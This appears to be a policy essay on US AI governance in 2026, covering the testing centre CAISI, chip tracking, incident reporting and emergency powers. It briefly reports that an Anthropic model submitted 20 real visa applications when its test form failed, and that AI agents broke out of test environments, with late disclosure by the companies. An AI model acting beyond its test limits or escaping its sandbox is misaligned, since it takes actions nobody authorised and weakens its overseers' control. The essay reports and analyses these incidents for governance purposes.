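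Keeping the rules secret is harder to justify than keeping the results secret, because an attacker gains little from knowing how many days a review takes or which agency runs it. The executive order calls for protections covering confidentiality and the use of models that developers hand over. These protections largely determine whether a racer or an entrencher could do anything with such a model besides test it. The public cannot check whether the protections are adequate while the framework is secret.

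### CAISI's part in the decision on Anthropic's models

In June, in the first big decision after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI is part of that department, but *Transformer* found that it had only a peripheral role in the decision. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and his office seems to have tested it a few days before it went offline, but the evaluation apparently had little influence. *Transformer* describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

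CAISI also played a marginal role when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and named the Commerce Department but not CAISI as a participant, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

This matters for the argument that governance capacity is dangerous in the wrong hands, because the sharpest government action against an AI company's products in these months did not depend on the testing office. Officials used another legal power, with little regard to the test. The episode is fairly consistent with Winter and Bullock's judgement that a very good evaluation office is unlikely to do harm, but less consistent with their hope that such an office would improve decisions.

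### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does much the same job as CAISI with far more money. *Transformer* puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million this year, including half of a two-year loan, and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the Associated Press leaves out the loan and puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI gets between $80 million and $90 million a year, close to what the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI.

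| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $10m, or about $15m with the loan | Roughly $80m to $90m |
| Staff | Under a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Publication | Reported halt in June 2026; assessments of two Chinese models followed | Extensive, but only on US systems until 2026 |
| Power to bind developers | None | None |

The last row of the table suggests that a testing body can have influence without legal powers. UK AISI cannot order a company to do anything, but according to *Transformer* it has more sway in its own government than CAISI has in Washington. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. In the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. That is suggestive,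 but CAISI may have reported weaknesses that the companies did not attribute to it or that officials wanted to keep secret.

In February 2025 the British government renamed UK AISI too, changing "Safety" to "Security". It said the institute would concentrate on serious threats such as cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, also said the institute's work would not change. That seems to have been roughly true for the most dangerous abilities. The institute was already testing cyber skills and safeguards under its old name, and it tested the same things in Kimi K3 and in the American models of 2026. The bigger change in its published work was the addition of Chinese models, a year after the renaming.

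A change of name is therefore weak evidence about what a testing body does. The British institute is also not much better protected against a change in who controls it. It belongs to a government department and publishes its reports because ministers allow it to. A different minister could probably stop the reports about as easily as officials in Washington did.

### Closer to the White House

By October the Trump administration had renamed the American centre again, this time as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president decided he preferred "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", as KUNR reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton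 as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton had called the technology a national security issue and rejected calls for a pause because other countries would carry on, so officials who answer to an elected president were openly treating AI as a race.

Eight days later *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre about six months earlier.

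This is a sensible remedy if CAISI's problem was that nobody listened to it. Some observers told the Associated Press in November that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Others feared that officials would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. More than three months after the framework's deadline, the centre still had no permanent head and its model reports were missing. The pause was meant to last only while officials implemented the order, but it had become hard to tell from a standing policy.

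The centre continued to publish guidance. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes them in detail. A steward would commission this kind of work. Developers can use the guidance to prepare for such incidents, but it does not include public information about which developers' models are causing them.

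### Capture, sidelining or a change of priorities

The record of what happened to CAISI could show capture, sidelining or a legitimate change of priorities, though critics of the administration tend to treat it all as one offence. Capture would mean that someone with a private or partisan interest shaped what the centre tests or finds. Sidelining would mean that decision-makers ignore the centre's results, even though it may be testing honestly. A legitimate change of priorities would mean that an elected government openly and lawfully gave the centre different work, which its opponents can criticise and a later government can reverse.

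The change of priorities explains much of what happened. Presidents are entitled to direct executive agencies, and this one had been open about wanting to beat China and disliking regulation. Asking the NSA to lead on cyber attacks is a defensible use of its expertise. But a government that claims a mandate for its priorities should let voters see them, which makes the unexplained removal of a web page and the secret framework hard to justify.

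The evidence is strongest for sidelining. The centre played a minor part in the decisions on Anthropic and OpenAI, the executive order didn't mention it, and it had far less money than its British counterpart. The evidence for capture is thinner. Burns lost his job at least partly because of his connection with a company the administration disliked, and the new reporting lines give political officials more opportunity to influence results. But none of the reporting identifies an altered finding or a test ordered to punish a critic. Either would be hard to detect in a classified process, so the lack of such reports is only weak evidence that neither has happened.

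The administration kept most of its governance capacity when it sidelined CAISI, which is consistent with the claim that every controller wants that capacity. CAISI kept testing, its results still circulated inside the government, and the NSA gained a testing role. The administration gave up publication, the one part of the process that takes choices away from a controller. CAISI had no legal duty to publish, so an instruction from the White House was enough to stop publication.

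Congress may soon receive the centre's findings too. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and promised many subpoenas, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January, their committees can demand the findings and question the officials who received them. They cannot tell the centre what to test unless Congress passes a law. Several bills to establish the centre in law are already circulating, but the White House will continue to direct the testing until one of them becomes law.

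## Compute registries and chip tracking as sources of knowledge and control

CAISI can test only the models that someone gives it. Officials could use a compute registry to find projects that nobody has told them about, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and those who sell the chips, house them and pay for their use all keep records. The United States began demanding some of those records under President Biden, stopped under President Trump, and in November 2026 began demanding different ones from data centres abroad.

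### Four fields and how officials could fill them

A full registry would record who owns the chips, where they are, who rents them and how much computing goes into each training run.

Governments can learn who owns advanced chips by requiring sellers or buyers to report it. Under the Commerce Department's November rule, most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need an export licence. Shipments to companies based in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report them every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

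A sales report goes out of date when somebody moves or resells the chip, so officials need a way to check where it is. They can inspect the site, accept a statement from the company, or get a signal from the chip itself. The last method is often called a ping. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometres. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if someone has copied its key to another machine. Timings from several servers can often identify the country the chip is in, but rarely the building.

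Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it, because a company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet. Cloud providers can find out through bank-style identity checks on customers and their owners. The November rule depends on such checks. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether they have Chinese owners. If the data centre won't provide this information, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. A data centre that refuses may therefore get no more chips, so it has a strong reason to answer even a government it distrusts.

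Developers can report the size of a training run, or a cloud provider can estimate it. If N chips each perform f operations a second and do useful work for a fraction u of the time t, the run uses

C = N · f · u · t operations.

A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about a month, on 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and do useful work 40 per cent of the time. The provider knows the number of chips and the length of the run from its own bills, but it can't easily tell from them whether the chips were used to train a new model or to answer questions with an old one.

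### What else the same records permit

| Field | Safety use | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Find everyone able to train a frontier model | Direct scarce chips to favoured firms |
| Location | Catch smuggling and know where to inspect | Choose targets for seizure or sabotage |
| Cloud customer | Notice a dangerous group renting a lot of compute | Identify a critic's cloud use |
| Size of training run | Know when a new model needs testing | Find a rival's project before it is public |

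The last row would interest a racer most, since a record of an unusually large training run could give months of warning about a competitor's next model. An entrencher would get more from the customer records, even if they contained only names, dates and amounts of computing. For example, an official could notice that a newspaper had rented a large block of chips the week after someone leaked government documents to it, and guess that it was using the chips to analyze them.

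Officials can do some harm with the data alone. They can tip off a favoured company about a competitor, leak a customer's name, or informally press a data centre to drop a client. To cut off someone's access to compute by law or by force, they also need the power to do something like refuse licences, seize hardware or disable chips remotely.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has a tracking system called Fleet Intelligence. Data-centre operators install a program on their servers to read information from the chips and send it to a cloud service run by Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program is read-only, so it supplies data but nobody can use it to turn a chip off.

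The November rule gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, powers as well as data. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS threatens to blacklist foreign companies that help others evade the rule, and to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. The rule also covers chips already in use. A data centre that starts renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies needs a licence even if it bought its chips years ago for something else. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would affect future shipments, but chips already installed would keep running.

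Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors a chip-tracking bill, plans to go further by proposing licences for operating advanced chips, which a system would verify before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A steward could use this system to make stolen chips worthless, but an entrencher could use it to cut off a critic's chips remotely by letting the licence lapse.

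American politicians already want to control chip sales for reasons unrelated to the dangers of any model. Congress considered giving American companies first refusal on advanced chips, but dropped the idea from last year's defence law after Nvidia opposed it. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) also quotes Trump's announcement that the United States would receive 25 per cent from sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Elected governments may reasonably pursue both aims, and a list of who holds how many chips would help them.

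### Executive Order 14110

The United States has come closest to a domestic registry with a reporting rule in Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023. Developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their models and the results of safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and total computing power. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

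The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for mobilising industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed the rule that Winter and Bullock consider cheap. It would have turned the reporting duty into quarterly reports. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the rule became final.

A new president was able to end the reporting duty with a signature, which offers some comfort to people who worry about permanent surveillance. Extending the duty would have been just as easy. The order allowed the commerce secretary to update the thresholds, so a different secretary could have lowered them enough to cover small companies, without asking Congress. Revocation stopped future reports but did not require officials to destroy the ones they already had.

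The Trump administration's next steps fit the model of a racer fairly well. It stopped asking American developers about their largest training runs, then demanded records that would reveal Chinese companies' use of American chips. A government worried mainly about losing to China would find the chip records very useful but have little use for reports on American training runs.

### Chip tracking in 2026

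BIS issued the November rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. Whether or not they did, BIS had formal authority over this tool but did not control its use.

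Congress is close to requiring location checks. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a tracking or inventory system for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December, the last committee chairman whose approval the act needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but this one was not yet law.

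The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method largely to the Commerce Department. The version a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to impose a requirement and would let it settle for "periodic" audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that smugglers who know when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. The objection is sound, though Rehman claims no legal expertise. The semiconductor industry's trade association had called the tracking requirements untested and possibly infeasible. Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

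Nvidia then acted ahead of legislation, announcing on 30 November that non-American neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to install Fleet Intelligence. The system already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and Nvidia plans to inspect sites after delivery. Before the new requirement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that not every customer using the software automatically shared location data with the company.

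This makes Nvidia a controller too. It had earlier made tracking a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia, which brings preferred access to its chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, also reports that the company told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Washington's policy and Nvidia's need to satisfy Congress probably explain both measures. But because Nvidia decides who gets scarce chips, it can enforce rules on its customers without a statute, and it could later do so for commercial reasons.

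In 2026, China has publicly objected more to American restrictions in general than to tracking. In July, its embassy in Washington condemned the plan to put the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills into the defence bill, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). After the November rule, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). The foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was regulating business between China and other countries (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*).

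In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that there were any. China has an obvious interest in untracked chips, but any foreign buyer might wonder whether a feature that reports a chip's location does anything else. Nvidia has published the source code of the program that operators install, so they can inspect it, but checking the chip itself is much harder.

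### What advocates and critics say about misuse

People who favour governing AI through compute have acknowledged these dangers for years. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) warns that taking the approach to extremes, especially for visibility and enforcement, could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. It recommends focusing on chips designed for AI supercomputers and excluding consumer hardware as far as possible. It also recommends privacy-preserving technology, regular reviews of which hardware to control, and procedural limits on the controls themselves. These safeguards are sensible, but they depend on whoever later controls the system being willing to keep them.

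Lawyers who studied the November rule warn that officials can change the legal meaning of old records, a danger that is easy to miss when designing a registry. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now maintains that renting capacity to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. If a cloud provider kept careful customer records in the meantime, those records may now be evidence against it.

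The government has a reasonable case. Since 2023 its rules have barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, which arguably covers chips sent to a data centre built to serve Chinese customers. Renting chips to those customers also defeats much of the purpose of banning their sale. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. Companies will have less reason to keep full records if they see old ones reinterpreted.

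### A few dozen sites or every customer

A registry limited to a few dozen of the largest data centres would contain very little about individuals, so neither an entrencher nor a racer could use it to find out what a particular journalist or opposition party was doing. It would list companies that have lawyers to defend them, and buildings that are already hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a town. An entrencher could still use it to put pressure on those companies, and a racer could learn something about their plans.

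Lower thresholds affect many more people. The November rule applies when a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides Chinese or other restricted companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is less than a hundredth of the cluster size in Executive Order 14110, if both are measured in 16-bit arithmetic. At full theoretical speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The licence requirement covers only restricted companies, but a data centre has to check all its customers to identify them. Small accounts matter too, because a large user can split its work among fifty of them.

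Thresholds may also have to fall for good safety reasons. Sastry and colleagues recognised that better algorithms and hardware would weaken controls based on compute, and that some specialised models could be dangerous even if they used little compute. If the compute needed for a given dangerous ability halved every year, a threshold that kept pace would take about seven years to fall from the cluster size in Biden's order to the level in the November rule.

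Exempting consumer hardware from a registry would protect somebody with a gaming computer, but not a researcher who rents data-centre chips by the hour. Cloud providers could report only customers above the threshold and keep the names of smaller ones to themselves. Most people would then stay out of the government's files, though an official with a subpoena could still ask for their names.

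## Incident reports and whistleblower channels and where the information goes

A registry of chips would not have revealed that an Anthropic model was applying for American visas. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a State Department form during a test, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

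Officials found out in October because Anthropic told them. A report like this usually starts with one person, such as an engineer reading test logs, who can tell a manager, an outside authority or nobody. If the information leaves the company, the recipient stores it, and analysts, other agencies or prosecutors may be able to look it up. Some of those readers can warn other developers or order a repair, while others can fine the company, leak its secrets or copy the trick the model used.

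### Why companies and employees hold back

A company is wary of reporting its own failures to a regulator that can fine it. It has less to fear from a body without enforcement powers, but it may decide that reporting to one is a waste of time. Other officials may also ignore what that body passes on, as they often did with CAISI's test results.

Suppose a company expects to lose R if it reports a failure, and to lose H if it hides the failure and someone finds out, which has probability q. If nothing else matters to it, the company reports when

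R < q · H.

If H is 10 and q is 20 per cent, the company will report only if it loses less than 2 by doing so. A government can therefore get more reports by promising leniency, punishing concealment harder or making discovery more likely. The likelihood of discovery seems to matter in AI. In 2026 OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of cases in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments. The disclosures often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered the breakout, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

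Besides fines, R includes the harm a company expects if the recipient shares its report with a competitor or with a military customer it is in a dispute with. For an employee, R may be the loss of a career, which the employer can cause however friendly the recipient is.

### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make software or network equipment to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. The same rules restrict what anyone may publish about a flaw before a fix is available, and forbid giving unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Many fixes take longer than two days, so the ministry often learns how to break into a product while its users are still exposed.

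A government that hears about a flaw early can protect its own hospitals and power stations, which is a good defensive reason for the rule. The ministry can also punish companies that tell others first. In late 2021 Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used all over the world, and told the foundation that maintains it. According to Chinese press reports, the ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not reported the flaw to it promptly.

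*Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency response centre, which makes vulnerability reports available to its technology partners. These partners include the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a security firm with past links to military hackers. The ministry's form asks how to trigger the flaw and has an optional field for uploading a working exploit.

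This is good evidence that Chinese intelligence can get the reports, but Cary and Del Rosso did not trace a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2022) comes closer to linking the reports to attacks. It describes Chinese groups using more previously unknown flaws, and calls this a likely result of the rule's first full year. The timing fits, but the increase could also have come from more funding for the groups or better detection by Microsoft.

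In 2017 the security company Recorded Future examined a separate vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security and found that it tended to publish the most dangerous flaws late, which would give state hackers time to use them. The database's operators later changed the original publication dates of at least 267 entries. Together, the evidence makes it likely that Chinese intelligence benefits from the 48-hour rule, though nobody outside China can say how often.

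Gold Eagle, the American clearing house for software flaws, is voluntary. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as a new option for companies that want to share flaws found by AI models, and names the Treasury among the agencies that manage it. Before the programme began, the Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) objected that such clearing houses give the state a better view of companies' algorithms and model weights. It preferred the established practice, in which whoever finds a flaw discloses it under shared industry norms. That practice keeps the government from building up a stock of unrepaired flaws, but when one flaw affects hundreds of products, it can leave nobody aware of the full extent of the problem.

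### How NASA protects pilots who report mistakes

American aviation took a different approach after a crash that a report might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

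The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports under what is now the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA still pays for most of it.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may phone the reporter for details. They then remove anything that might identify the reporter and return the slip bearing the reporter's name as proof of filing. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or another body that can fix it. It also puts many anonymous accounts in a public database. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. It says it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

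An FAA regulation bars the agency from using these reports to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or suspension for anyone who reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations, does not excuse a lack of competence, and is not available to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are not protected. NASA sends reports about accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, and reports about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the names still attached.

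NASA cannot order an airline to do anything, but people with power take its alerts seriously. The FAA has inspectors, legal powers and its own sources of information, so aviation doesn't need a single recipient of reports to be both trusted and obeyed. The drawback is that NASA's numbers can't be used to measure how common a mistake is, because reporting is voluntary.

An AI incident reporting system modeled on aviation's would have trouble hiding who sent a report. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among hundreds of thousands. Only a few companies, however, train frontier models, and a description of the model and its test might immediately identify the company. A neutral recipient could still keep the report from regulators, but the law would have to protect the whole report and not only the sender's name.

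### What the AI laws do with a report

The main AI reporting laws in Europe and the American states send reports to public authorities that can punish a developer or may pass the report to someone who can. These laws have no equivalent of NASA, which collects aviation safety reports but has no power to penalize the people or companies involved.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | What stays confidential | Who else may see it |
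|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay | Trade secrets and other protected information | National authorities, where appropriate |
| California's SB 53 | The state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Reports are exempt from public-records requests | The governor, legislature, other state agencies and the federal government |
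| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |

The EU system puts the most power in one place, because the Commission can both receive a report and fine the company that sent it. Under a separate duty, companies report incidents involving high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to national market regulators, which must tell the Commission. The confidentiality rules protect commercial secrets from outsiders, but they allow authorities to exchange information and criminal investigators to obtain it.

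In California, the emergency office receives the reports and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That looks a little like the split between NASA and the FAA, except that the emergency office may share the reports with other state agencies. Officials must weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sending a report on. California's law does not control what federal officials do with a report once they have it.

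These laws also miss much of what a pilot would report. SB 53 covers incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes catastrophe more likely, so twenty useless visa applications probably wouldn't qualify. The voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published in October are broader. According to National Law Review, they cover near-misses and significant uninstructed actions that breach an operator's controls. But they treat an agent hijacked by an outsider's hidden commands as instructed, so a hijacking would count as an ordinary cyber incident at most.

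A wider definition of a reportable incident gives safety officials the kind of early warnings that make aviation reporting useful. It also gives whoever holds the reports a more detailed account of each company's weaknesses, most of which have not harmed anyone.

### Employees who go around the company

An incident law relies on the company to report itself. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the employees were not yet illegal. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

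California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees have only California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking. New York left AI-specific protection out of the RAISE Act, so workers there rely on the state's general labour law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and requires authorities to keep a reporter's identity confidential, with exceptions for investigations and court cases. The AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

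It is hard to stay anonymous in a small team. If only six people knew about a failed safety test, a report about it may reveal who wrote it even without a name. A law against retaliation helps if the employer fires the whistleblower, but it doesn't stop a hostile official from reading the report and telling the employer who probably wrote it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The federal government began building its own reporting channel in October through the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump told the force to keep the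 country in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans.

The Super Intelligence Force's charter calls for a review of how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and for advice on strengthening the federal response under existing powers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed by Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also calls for preventing overregulation.

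On 9 October, a day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms, the task force declared, without waiting for the review, that AI companies must disclose and remedy incidents. Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day countdown that ends on 12 February 2027, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

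Michael got the job of building the reporting system, which the White House said would give the government early warnings of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the White House also promised in the same statement a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, with the Justice Department and the FTC as members.

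The administration has good reasons to want prompt reports. Its own websites were among the targets, the companies had been slow to disclose, and an intelligence chief is well placed to notice if foreign hackers are using the same methods. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said that the task force had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat, which is what a steward would do too.

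The charter and Trump's announcement show that the people designing the channel have an explicit goal of winning a race, but not that intelligence agencies will use the reports for their own operations. They could, because Clayton oversees agencies that break into foreign networks, and an account of how a model escaped from a sealed test environment could help them do that. The evidence on China shows a route from the ministry to the intelligence service, but there is no comparable evidence for the American system, which was still being built. The published accounts of the charter give no rule on how long officials may keep a report, who may search it, or whether they may use it against the company that sent it.

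Anthropic has a particular reason to care about the answers, because it would be describing its failures to a senior official of the department that had declared it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to organise criminal and civil cases involving AI and to serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. CISA, the civilian agency that normally works with companies on cyber defence, has no seat on Clayton's group. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports experts' worry that this could make it harder for the group to work with power companies, banks and other operators of critical infrastructure.

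At a meeting on 12 November the task force moved towards leniency, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays Bloomberg's report, based on an unnamed official, that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. The official statement, as CNA reported it, fits Geller's version better because it referred to helping critical infrastructure providers report without fear of legal consequences.

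If AI companies do get the relief, it will be much weaker than a pilot's. The FAA's promise is in a regulation and has lasted half a century, whereas the task force only asked agencies to hold back for a year, with a possible extension. A company deciding whether to report a serious failure has to consider what an agency might do with the report once that period ends.

Michael was still working on national reporting standards at the November meeting. On 3 December the force met the companies that had signed Trump's voluntary AI safety accord. They agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The article gives no date for the incident-reporting rules.

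## Emergency and national-security powers in the 2026 disputes

The federal government had already used national-security powers against Anthropic twice in one year when the company told the State Department about the visa forms. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain in March 2026, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of its models in June. Testing bodies and registries mostly give officials information, while national-security powers let officials cut a company off from its customers within hours, and the company can contest the decision only afterwards.

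### How officials can act within hours

The laws behind these powers let officials act on broad grounds and with little notice. Under the Defense Production Act, the president may act when he considers it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. Officials who want to bar a contractor from federal work must normally give their reasons and hear a reply, but on national-security grounds they can often skip or postpone that step. The Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China.

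Secrecy makes an order harder to contest, because a company can't rebut reasons it hasn't seen. Anthropic received the documents behind its designation only after it had sued. Judges are also reluctant to overrule the executive on national security, since they know less about the threat and a mistake could lead to deaths.

A steward needs this speed as much as anyone. If criminals find a way to turn a new model against hospitals, officials can't spend three months collecting public comments.

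Officials used or threatened to use four laws in the 2026 disputes.

| Law | Original purpose | Trigger | What officials can do | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Mobilise industry for the Korean War | The president judges that the national defence calls for it | Make companies put government orders first, and allocate scarce goods | Ordinary federal courts |
| Export controls (current statute 2018) | Keep militarily useful technology from rivals | Officials see a threat to national security or foreign policy | Require a licence to send technology abroad or share it with foreigners in the United States | Very limited, because Congress exempted most decisions from the usual review |
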